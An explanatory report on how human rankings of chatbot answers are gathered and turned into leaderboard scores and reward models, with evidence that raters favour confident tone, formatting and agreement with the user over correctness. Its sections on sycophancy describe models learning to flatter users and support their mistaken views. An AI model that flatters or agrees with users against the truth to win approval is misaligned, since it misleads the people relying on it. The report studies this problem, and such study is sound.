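# Why human rankings of AI answers can favour jokes, evasions and flattery over correct answers

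## How people rank answers and how rankings become scores

A preference comparison is a person's judgement that one answer from an AI system is better than another answer to the same prompt. Companies that build chatbots collect very large numbers of these judgements. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text how to produce more of it. Many requests, such as a letter of apology or an explanation of inflation for a ten-year-old, have no answer key. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training with human feedback, Lambert explains that developers use comparisons because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

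Developers use the collected comparisons, called preference data, to evaluate and train models. Public leaderboards such as Arena rank chatbots by how often their answers win. To train a chatbot, developers build a second model that predicts which answers people will like, then adjust the chatbot to produce more of them. In this report, a "rater" is anyone who chooses between answers, whether a paid worker, an expert or a member of the public.

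A choice of this kind is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it may seem. Lambert notes that the winning answer is often only better than the others shown, and all of them may be wrong. The rater may have missed an error, enjoyed a joke or preferred an answer that agreed with them. In every case, the developer receives the same record that the rater chose A over B.

### From prompt to vote

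Visitors to Arena, a free public website, start by typing any prompt they like. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described the site under its original name, when about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes. Paid projects often give raters a prompt that somebody else wrote. OpenAI took most of the comparison prompts for InstructGPT, the model that led directly to ChatGPT, from customers who were trying out earlier versions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The project's roughly 40 contractors had to infer what the customer had wanted, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear.

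Raters then see the answers, usually two, from different models or from one model that answered twice. Ouyang and colleagues showed between four and nine at a time because a longer ranking yields many more comparisons. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives thirty-six. Careful researchers hide which model wrote each answer and shuffle the sides on which the answers appear. The guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) call for both, so that neither loyalty to a company nor a habit of picking the left-hand answer can skew the result.

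The instructions given to raters vary widely. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early project at the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues asked raters to choose the more helpful and honest response, told them that lying isn't helpful, and otherwise let them decide what "helpful" meant. Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed guidance, which put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when raters labelled the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Raters can prefer a different answer from the same pair under each order, so "humans preferred A" means little without the instructions they were given.

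The strictest version appears in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026). Its raters saw the reference answer next to the two responses and had to judge correctness first. They could use length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. Most projects can't do this because they use preferences where they have no reference answer.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took about seven minutes on average (419 seconds) to make a simple choice between two answers, though the researchers had picked hard prompts with long replies. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) encouraged raters to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair of research reports, and flagged pairs judged in under three minutes to be judged again. Visitors to Arena decide for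 themselves how much to read before voting.

The research-report project then made raters choose one answer, and a majority of at least three raters settled close cases. Other projects ask how much better the winner is. Bai and colleagues used an eight-step scale with no midpoint. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, used a six-step scale, also with no tie, but let raters declare that neither response was valid. Arena voters can choose either answer, "tie" or "both are bad".

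Weak preferences are not very stable. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The sample is tiny, but because of this result the researchers tested their models only on pairs where the rater had said "much better".

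In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 30–40% of votes in three Arena datasets were draws. Rating systems usually count a draw as half a win for each side, which pulls the two models' scores together. Tang and colleagues doubted that a draw means the models are equally good. Their findings supported this doubt, since their predictions of later results improved by a relative 1–3% when they stopped updating scores after draws. Closeness in score had almost no bearing on whether a vote ended in a draw. The question mattered more, with draws about 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, presumably because voters have little reason to prefer one correct answer to a factual question over another.

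Some researchers discard ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) does so on the ground that decisive votes carry the most information about which model is ahead. That is reasonable for telling two models apart, but if Tang and colleagues are right, the remaining votes come somewhat more often from questions of taste.

"Both are bad" is the only Arena button that records a judgement of absolute quality, and voters' standard for pressing it changes over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. About 17% of the votes were "both are bad". In fourteen pairs that were often compared in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Voters became harder to please, but the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat during 2024. A model can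 therefore keep its lead on a leaderboard while more voters find neither answer acceptable.

Developers clean the data before computing scores. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, however strong they were. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per pair and removed the pair if any rater had called both responses invalid. They kept the three judgements that agreed best, discarded the pair if those were still more than two steps apart, and averaged the three otherwise. They did not train on pairs whose average rounded to a tie. Agreement in the finished dataset is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), partly because of this filtering, as the researchers acknowledge.

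The practices described here come from projects that published their methods, and the largest companies may work differently. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it.

### Who judges, and what they can check

Bai and colleagues recruited crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They selected workers for the quality of their writing and conversation, on the theory that good conversationalists would also be good judges. Roughly 20 prolific workers accounted for about 80% of the early data. A crowdworker can judge whether a reply addresses the prompt, reads clearly and avoids contradicting itself. With more time, they could also look up a claim, but the researchers neither expected nor got much fact-checking. Workers often preferred replies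 with broken web links, an error that one click would have exposed. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

Experts can check more than other raters can. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science and mathematics prompts and work experience in software engineering for code. Raters could search the web but not use language models, and they had to justify each preference in a sentence or two. But under the guidelines they had to skip any request for medical, legal or financial advice, which leaves out many of the questions where a wrong answer does the most damage. Even an expert may not know what the person who wrote a prompt wanted. Ouyang and colleagues raise this problem about their own contractors, who may misjudge the intention behind a prompt when they have only the prompt to read.

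Users who vote on replies to their own prompts know what they wanted and can tell whether a reply suits their purpose. But they often asked because they did not know the answer, so they may be unable to judge whether a reply is correct.

Chiang and colleagues compared Arena users' votes with expert judgements. They drew 160 votes at random from two pairings of models and gave the same prompts and answers to graduate students at Berkeley, who fact-checked them with search engines for three to five minutes each. Users agreed with these experts in 73–83% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 79–90%. The researchers attributed the difference mostly to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. When the experts disagreed with each other, it was usually because the prompt had no single right answer.

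They read this as evidence of decent vote quality, and for ranking models that far apart it probably is. But the users' errors tended to favour the weaker model, so GPT-4-Turbo won by less with them than with the experts, who checked the facts. Against Llama-2-13b, a much weaker model, it won 81% of the users' votes and 87% and 89% of the two experts' votes. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, it won 76% of the users' votes and 83% and 89% of the experts'.

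Asking raters for their reasons only partly reveals why they preferred an answer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), NVIDIA's predecessor to the dataset above, about 90% of written justifications mentioned correctness, clarity or other qualities close to helpfulness. Style came up in 6%, and agreement with the user in about 1%. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidance had worked. It may have, but raters gave their reasons after reading guidelines that told them which reasons were good, and a rater swayed by a confident tone is unlikely to write that down.

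### From votes to scores

Suppose a thousand votes have come in. The standard way to turn them into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Every competitor gets one number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how often one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), converts x, the first answer's score minus the second's, into the probability p that the first answer wins. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%. The inverse formula, ln(p / (1 − p)), converts the probability back into the difference in scores. This quantity is called the "log-odds" because it is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. Since the predictions depend only on differences, adding ten to every score doesn't change them, and analysts can put the zero anywhere.

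On a leaderboard the competitors are models, and each has one score. A reward model works on single answers. It is a language model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, and once trained it can score answers that no human has ever seen. To fit one, developers feed it pairs in which a human has marked a winner, and minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(reward of chosen answer − reward of rejected answer)

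The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, which raises the rewards of answers that resemble winners and lowers those of answers that resemble losers. The formula has no term for whether the chosen answer is true, so truth affects the reward only to the extent that it affected people's rankings.

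Leaderboards usually report scores in the style of chess's Elo ratings, in which a lead of d points predicts a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Setting this formula equal to the sigmoid shows that one unit of log-odds equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174, Elo points. Bai and colleagues give the same conversion for their reward model. A lead of 100 points, which looks large in a table, predicts a win rate of 64%.

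Arena still works in roughly this way. According to Arena's *FAQ*, anyone may vote, votes count only if they are cast while the models are anonymous, and a Bradley-Terry model produces the scores. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before a model can appear and describes a reweighting that corrects for some pairs of models being compared more often than others. Leaderboards and reward models have also begun to overlap. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) announced on July 30 another ranking, in which the judges are reward models built on millions of user votes.

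Giving each answer a single score is a strong simplification. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the usual assumptions are that every answer has one fixed value and that votes vary only because of raters' random biases, which follow one particular bell-shaped curve. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says the score has to combine the effects of honesty, tone, format and length with those of the rater's culture and the design of the screen.

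### What developers do with the scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a chatbot to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. Ouyang and colleagues did this in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers and the researchers trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, the contractors ranked answers and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Third, the chatbot answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers without any human judging them, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Because a chatbot can produce strange text that happens to score well, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the chatbot's output became less like its output before the third step. Bai and colleagues used the same kind of penalty but gave it very little weight.

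Best-of-N uses the same scores without changing the chatbot. The chatbot writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. Bai and colleagues, who called the method rejection sampling, mostly used N = 16.

### A correct answer, a joke and an evasion

In an invented example, someone asks why cats' eyes shine in the dark. Answer C, "A reflective layer behind the retina sends light back out," is correct and dry. Answer J, "Somebody left the high beams on," is a joke. Answer E, "Many factors affect how eyes look at night," is an evasion. Raters prefer J to C in 55% of votes and C to E in 70%.

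If E's score is set at 0, the scores of C and J follow from the votes. The odds of C beating E are 70 to 30, and the logarithm of 70/30 is 0.85, so C scores 0.85. The odds of J beating C are 55 to 45, which adds 0.20, so J scores 1.05. In Elo terms, C is about 147 points above E, and J is about 182 above E. The formula also predicts that J should beat E in sigmoid(1.05), or 74%, of votes, although nobody has compared the two. Real raters may not vote that way. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X when different qualities decide different comparisons. For example, someone might forgive a joke when the other answer is dry, but find it irritating when the other answer is a polite evasion.

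If a reward model learned these scores exactly, best-of-N would choose the joke whenever all three answers were available, even though the correct answer got 45% of the votes between C and J.

Suppose that 60% of the raters who cast those votes cannot check the explanation about the retina, and that they choose the joke three times in four. The other 40% know the answer and choose the correct reply three times in four.

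| Raters | Share of all raters | Choose the joke | Votes for the joke, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot check the answer | 60% | 75% | 45 |
| Know the answer | 40% | 25% | 10 |
| Everyone | 100% | 55% | 55 |

The joke still wins 55% of the votes in this divided crowd. A crowd in which every rater had a 55% chance of choosing the joke would produce the same total and the same scores. The two crowds call for different conclusions, because in the divided one the raters who know the answer prefer the correct reply by three to one. The score doesn't show why raters chose an answer or what they knew, and more votes of the same kind would not recover this information. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal what mixture of raters produced them. To identify the mixture, each rater has to rank at least three answers.

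Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that influences the vote but that the reward model doesn't receive. They proved that a Bradley-Terry fit, given enough comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, ranks answers by their average rate of winning against the alternatives. Election theorists call this rule the Borda count, and it ignores how much each choice mattered to the person making it. Suppose the raters also gave marks out of ten. The 40% who know the answer give the correct reply 9 and the joke 3, because they can see that the joke explains nothing. The other 60% give the correct reply 5 and the joke 6. The correct reply has the higher average mark, 6.6 to 4.8, but loses the vote because most raters prefer the joke.

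The result also depends on who the raters are, even when the replies stay the same. In this example, the joke's share of the vote falls by half a percentage point for every extra percentage point of raters who know the answer. The two replies tie when 50% of raters know it, and the correct reply wins 55 to 45 when 60% do.

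## What raters notice and what they miss

In the example about cats' eyes, the raters who could not check the explanation could still see at a glance whether an answer was friendly, confident, complete and neatly laid out. To find out whether it was true, they would have needed to know some biology or look it up. A reply to a longer question may contain a dozen claims that need this kind of checking. A false claim usually reads just like a true one, so a rater can't tell from the text which claims to look up.

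### Quality marks and error counts

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early experiment on how much errors matter to raters. It used 900 texts, which were product descriptions, summaries of news articles and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of them and people wrote the rest. One group of crowdworkers rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important. Another group marked whether each text contained each of ten types of error. The types included factual errors, refusals of reasonable requests, repetition, irrelevance and inconsistency, which here means misstating something in the request, such as the article to be summarised.

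The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality mark when the others stayed the same. Refusals lowered it the most, much more than factual errors or inconsistencies did. Four types had no measurable effect, but they were so rare that the experiment would have been unlikely to detect an effect.

A small effect could mean that raters didn't notice the factual errors, or that they noticed and didn't much mind. The design also makes the effect look smaller than it is. In this first experiment, a text counted as factually wrong if other crowdworkers had said so, and they often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.64 for factual errors, compared with 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect agreement. When many of the labels are wrong, each group includes texts that belong in the other, which shrinks the difference between their quality marks.

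As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer to a different prompt. Raters marked it below the other answer more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these misplaced answers, which came from the same models and should have been no worse on either count. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression first and let it influence how they judge each error. If so, raters will miss errors in answers that make a good first impression.

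Raters neglect errors partly because they don't look for them. When crowdworkers searched each text for errors before marking its overall quality, their marks reflected the errors more closely than those of the group that judged only quality.

### How assertive wording hides errors

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone of the texts by giving the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative and persuasive, to sound cautious and unsure, to use simple language, or to use complex language. They collected 1,500 texts in total, including some written without any such instruction. Separate groups of crowdworkers judged quality, errors, and how assertive and complex the writing was. The researchers also checked 300 texts themselves, because the instructions might have changed how many mistakes the models made.

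The table gives the share of texts with factual errors, leaving out texts that refused the request.

| Tone of the text | Crowdworkers reported errors in | Researchers found errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. They marked about one assertive text as wrong for every eleven that the researchers would have marked. For cautious texts, they marked more than half as many as the researchers would have. The cautious texts probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

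These crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 per pair of texts, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two texts for every type of error. The Berkeley graduate students who checked Arena answers spent three to five minutes on the facts alone.

Crowdworkers also missed errors they could have found by reading carefully, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. A rater can spot an inconsistency just by comparing the answer with the request above it. In the assertive texts, crowdworkers reported inconsistencies in 2.6% of cases and the researchers in 19.3%. The figures for repetition, which a rater can spot from the answer alone, were 1.2% and 10.5%. Complex language had a weaker effect. It also made repetition harder to notice,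 but crowdworkers reported factual errors about as often in complex texts as in simple ones.

The researchers' own figures are less certain than the crowdworkers'. They divided their 300 texts among five styles, about 60 each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three texts. They also admit that they were not strictly unbiased judges. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the assertive texts were less accurate than ordinary ones, but it is good evidence that crowdworkers missed most of the errors in both and missed more when the writing was assertive.

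Answers that raters found more assertive also got higher quality marks. The correlation was 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and for complexity it was 0.53. This could be because raters like assertive writing, or because they describe any good answer as assertive. The hidden instructions changed the tone on purpose, so their effects partly test this. Instructions to sound assertive raised the quality marks slightly, and instructions to sound cautious produced the lowest marks of all. Tone therefore seems to explain some of the correlation, though a model that pretends not to know a subject may also write a less useful answer.

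### Taking votes apart

Hosking and colleagues had to recruit separate groups to rate quality and mark errors. Developers already hold millions of comparisons that record only which answer raters preferred. Researchers have found a way to estimate from these comparisons what raters liked about the answers.

They begin with a list of features, such as "truthful", "polite" or "funny". For each pair of answers and each feature, somebody, nowadays usually a language model, decides which answer has more of it. The feature gets the value +1 if answer A has more, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The researchers then fit a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the vote from these values:

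P(A beats B) = sigmoid(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Each x is the value of one feature, and each w is a weight fitted to make the predictions match the actual votes as closely as possible. The formula resembles the Bradley-Terry model, but uses a sum over features instead of the difference between two scores. If the answers differ in only one feature, the sum is that feature's weight. A weight of 0 gives each answer a 50% chance, a positive weight favours the answer with more of the feature, and a negative weight favours the answer with less.

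Suppose the weights were 0.5 for correctness, 0.3 for assertiveness and 0.3 for completeness. A correct answer would beat an incorrect one in 62% of votes if they were equally assertive and complete. If the incorrect answer was both more assertive and more complete, the sum would be 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the correct answer would win only 48% of votes, even though correctness has the largest weight.

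Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, applied the method to 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. They used one language model, Claude 2, to suggest features and another, GPT-4, to label every pair for 23 of them. From these labels alone, the formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the votes in comparisons that had not been used to fit it. A large reward model trained on the same dataset, which took the full answers as input, predicted about 72%.

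Even the strongest single feature raised an answer's chance of winning only from 50% to about 56%, but an answer with four advantages of that size would win about 72% of the time. Raters favoured answers that GPT-4 had labelled more truthful, but also those that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of a vote, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone was a better one.

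Raters who value the truth will still produce these results if they also like agreement and confidence. These preferences conflict whenever the user is wrong, because a truthful answer then has to disagree with the user.

### Severe, moderate and minor errors

The label "more truthful" doesn't distinguish a slightly wrong date from an answer that is wrong from start to finish. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) separated errors by severity in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*. They took about 5,200 votes from Arena, leaving out ties and longer conversations, and sorted them into groups such as code, advice and creative writing. GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger successor to GPT-4, labelled the answers for 29 properties and listed each answer's errors as severe, moderate or minor, depending on how much they affected its correctness. To help GPT-4-Turbo find errors, the researchers gave it a reference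 answer it had written beforehand.

They also asked 32 language models to choose between the same answers and fitted a separate formula to each model's choices. The table gives the average chance that a judge prefers an answer with fewer errors of one kind when everything else is equal.

| The answer has fewer | Arena users | GPT-4-Turbo | Highest of the other 31 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| severe errors | 63% | 76% | 65% |
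| moderate errors | 52% | 58% | 56% |
| minor errors | 49% | 50% | 51% |

Users cared about severe errors, but the answer with more of them would still have won 37% of the time. Moderate errors made almost no difference to their choices, and minor errors made none.

How much errors mattered to users depended heavily on the task. On exam questions, avoiding severe errors mattered more than any other property. For code, users most favoured novelty, rich information and length, and for advice, they most favoured rich information, length and good formatting. The result for code is surprising because users can test code by running it. Perhaps many voted without doing so.

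The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo exaggerates how careless people are. GPT-4-Turbo found the errors and then acted as a judge, so any mistake it overlooked was missing from the list, and any correct statement it took for a mistake counted against the answer in both roles. This gave it an advantage over users, some of whom may have been punishing real errors it had missed. The other 31 models had no part in the labelling, so they provide a fairer comparison. The one most sensitive to severe errors reached 65%, barely above the users' 63%.

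Errors were also harder to label than style. Four of the researchers checked GPT-4-Turbo's work on 100 answers. They agreed with its rating for "funny" in 98 cases and for "admit limits" in 95, but accepted its full list of errors in only 75. Unreliable labels make an effect look smaller than it is, as in Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, and here they hide more of the effect of errors than of tone. The fitting procedure also starts by assuming that each property probably has little or no influence, and with only a few hundred votes in most groups, there may not have been enough evidence to detect a weak influence. The safest conclusion is that severe errors lose an answer far more votes than moderate or minor ones do. The figures can't show that users are completely indifferent to minor errors.

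### Jokes, admitted limits and support for the user's opinion

Three of Li and colleagues' properties bear directly on jokes, evasions and flattery.

The researchers defined "funny" as showing wit or comic timing, with puns, jokes or playful language. It was not among the three properties Arena users most preferred, or the three they least preferred, in any of the 16 groups of questions they examined. This is weak evidence about whether jokes win votes, because the answers contained hardly any. The average answer scored 0.08 for humour on a scale from 0 to 3.

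"Admit limits" covers statements such as "I cannot access the internet" and admissions of a mistake. It was among the users' three least preferred properties in 14 of the 16 groups, all except exam questions and functional writing, such as emails and job applications. The dislike was especially clear in chat and in replies to unsafe requests. GPT-4-Turbo put it in its bottom three in only four groups. However, the label covers different kinds of reply. An assistant that says it can't do something may be honestly admitting ignorance, refusing a dangerous request or avoiding an easy question, and a user might have good reason to mark down the last.

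An answer can "support stances" only when the user has expressed an opinion, as in 388 of the sampled questions. In this group, users preferred that property most, ahead of rich information and good formatting. They cared much less about having their own mistakes corrected. In the 401 questions that contained a mistake or bias, users favoured relevance, few severe errors and rich information, while correcting the mistake ranked first in GPT-4-Turbo's preferences.

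An answer can support a user's opinion because the opinion is right, and the label doesn't distinguish this from flattery. So Sharma and colleagues followed their regression with an experiment on statements they had checked and believed to be false.

### Association and cause

A regression on existing votes can attribute one feature's effect to another. For example, long answers tend to contain more information, and confident answers may also be better organised. When two features usually occur together, there are few examples from which to estimate their separate effects. If a feature is left out of the regression, its effect can also be attributed to the features that are included.

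Sharma and colleagues tested how much this affected their results. They refitted the formula six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and then repeated the analysis with one feature hidden at a time. The weights changed somewhat, but agreement with the user remained near the top. The researchers had trouble separating agreement with users' stated views from agreement with their implied views, so they reported the combined effect. These tests make it less likely that the result is an accident of the sample or of one feature on the list, but they can't rule out an influence that nobody labelled.

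The formula also assumes that each feature has the same effect regardless of the others. But raters might like confidence in a correct answer and dislike it in one they know is wrong, and the single weight for confidence would then be an average of the two reactions. Li and colleagues mention this limitation. They reduced it by fitting each type of question separately, but they did not fit separate weights for correct and incorrect answers.

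Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that answers emphasising environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often than the others in a dataset called Community Alignment. The raters were probably rejecting answers that went off topic. When the researchers read the comparisons, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

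A misleading association can be as harmful for developers as a real preference. A reward model trained on these comparisons could learn to give low scores to answers about sustainability, even when the user asked about it.

### Newer datasets

The earlier studies could only find preferences for features that the researchers had thought of, so Movva and colleagues used a method that looks for features automatically. Software converts each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its content, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. A language model examines pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what they have in common, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep the description only if another language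 model applies it to 300 further pairs and the results match the network's more closely than chance would explain. Finally, they use regression to predict votes from each feature, holding answer length constant.

They analysed seven datasets this way. In predicting raters' choices, their features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a trained reward model did. In one dataset, some raters had explained their choices in writing, but the method had no access to these explanations. At least one active feature matched the rater's explanation in 60% of comparisons, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

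Across the datasets, raters liked direct, relevant answers and clear formatting. On Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised the win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusals lowered it by 31. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the win rate by 14 percentage points. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that raters dislike answers that admit limits, but it comes from different votes and from features that nobody chose in advance.

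Other preferences varied between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Arena and Reddit but lowered it in Anthropic's data. On Reddit, where people vote on comments in discussion forums, definitive answers without qualifications gained 8 points. But in PRISM, a project that encouraged people to discuss contentious topics such as abortion and religion with chatbots, answers that asserted definite opinions lost 8 points to more neutral ones. Assertiveness seems to help most when the rater wants information and to hurt when the rater expects balance.

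Movva and colleagues' results can't show whether raters have become better at noticing errors, because the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. They did this because correctness might dominate the votes on those questions and their method is unlikely to detect correctness.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) kept factual questions and measured accuracy directly in *LFQA-HP-1M*. Their dataset contains 1.3 million comparisons between long answers to about 300,000 questions, mostly "how" and "why" questions. They used automatic tools to score the answers in a sample of 5,074 comparisons for nine qualities, then fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer people preferred. Coherence had the largest weight, at 0.59, followed by completeness at 0.41. Factual accuracy had a weight of 0.05. The regression correctly predicted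 68% of the votes, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which predicted 69% by reading the answers.

The weight for relevance is a reason for caution, even though the result as a whole looks like strong evidence that raters reward what they can see. Relevance received a weight of −0.31, as if people preferred answers that missed the point, which contradicts both Li and colleagues and Movva and colleagues. Jahan and colleagues suggest that long-winded answers may have scored well for relevance and lost anyway. Perhaps a likelier reason is that relevance overlaps with coherence and completeness, and the formula divided the credit badly among the three. If the formula's weight for relevance is so wrong, its weight for factual accuracy may be wrong too.

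The dataset's contents are also older than its date suggests, because its creators assembled it from existing collections. About 70% of the sample comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where the raters were forum users voting on comments. The dataset counts a comment as preferred to another if it was posted later and still scored higher. Most of the remaining votes concern chatbots from 2023 or earlier.

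The evidence on recent models is uneven. Movva and colleagues found that formatting and refusals still had large effects in Arena data available in May 2025, which included votes on much stronger models than Li and colleagues had. The best measurements of missed errors are still from 2023 and 2024, on models that made many crude mistakes. Raters may find it harder to catch newer models' mistakes, because a model that writes well and gets most things right leaves fewer obvious clues. Li and colleagues' figures also suggest this, because moderate and minor errors had almost no effect on users' votes, and these will make up a larger share of the remaining errors if better models make fewer severe ones.

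## Jokes, warmth and formatting

In the example about cats' eyes, the joke won because most raters could not check the explanation. But many jokes that win votes are good answers, and the ranking goes wrong only when the joke replaces the answer. Someone who types "Roast my haircut" wants to laugh, so a sober assessment would be a worse reply. A joke can also accompany a correct answer, as in "A reflective layer behind the retina sends light back out, so your cat comes with high beams." Raters who prefer this to the dry version still get the correct explanation.

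A leaderboard that pools all its votes mixes these cases. Suppose a playful model and a plain one meet in 100 comparisons:

| What the joke does | Comparisons | Playful model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the user the fun they asked for | 20 | 16 |
| Accompanies a correct answer | 40 | 22 |
| Replaces the answer | 40 | 14 |
| All | 100 | 52 |

The playful model scores higher overall, although raters preferred the plain one in 26 of the 40 cases where the joke replaced the answer. A developer who saw only the total might conclude that all jokes help.

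### What is known about jokes

There is little direct evidence on jokes, and the existing studies of votes don't separate jokes that replace a correct answer from other jokes. Li, Zhou and colleagues found no clear effect of humour, but their sample contained hardly any. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes helped on Arena, but they had removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their result is weak evidence about jokes that replace a correct answer.

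*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested 40 traits, including "uses more humour", on 10,000 Arena conversations from the summer of 2024. A language model decided which answer in each pair had more of a trait, and the researchers measured how well these labels matched the votes. Humour was not among the five traits voters rewarded most or the five they punished most. But the measure multiplies agreement with the votes by the share of pairs in which the trait applies, so a rare trait gets a low value even if voters strongly favour it.

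*The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, October 2026) treats humour as one of seven dimensions of a chatbot's personality. In three experiments with 395 people in total, changing the personality affected how satisfied people were, whether they wanted to keep using the chatbot and how much it felt like a social presence. None of these is a judgement of whether an answer is correct.

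*Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust* (2026) describes a more relevant experiment. Participants sort boxes with a simulated robot, which makes an error and then apologises either with humour or in generic words. They then rate their trust in the robot and the seriousness of the error. This could show whether a joke makes a mistake seem less serious. However, participants learn from the apology that the robot made a mistake, whereas a chatbot usually gives a wrong answer without apologising.

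Researchers could test the effect directly by writing correct and incorrect answers to the same factual questions, each with and without a joke, and counting how often raters chose the incorrect ones. None of these studies did that, so the idea that raters prefer jokes to correct answers rests mostly on inference from tone, length and formatting, which researchers have studied much more.

### Style control

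Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced style control to Arena in August 2024. This is a statistical adjustment that estimates what a model's score would be if its answers had the same style as its opponents'. It adds a weighted sum of style differences to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …)

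Each z is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, and each w is the weight of that feature. The first version covered length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length,

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

with both lengths in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens each time.

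Suppose model X always writes 300 tokens, model Y always writes 100, and X wins 55% of their comparisons. The log-odds of a win for X are 0.20, so X leads by 0.20, or about 35 Elo points, under the ordinary formula. The length difference z is 200/400, or 0.5. If the weight for length is 1, length accounts for 0.5 of the log-odds, and the difference in scores is 0.20 − 0.5 = −0.30. X is now about 52 Elo points behind, and the formula predicts it would win only 43% of votes if both models wrote answers of the same length.

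In this example X and Y never vary their lengths, so the weight on length can't be estimated from their own votes and has to come from the rest of the data. If models generally do better than their usual scores predict when their answer is the longer one, the fitting procedure gives length a positive weight.

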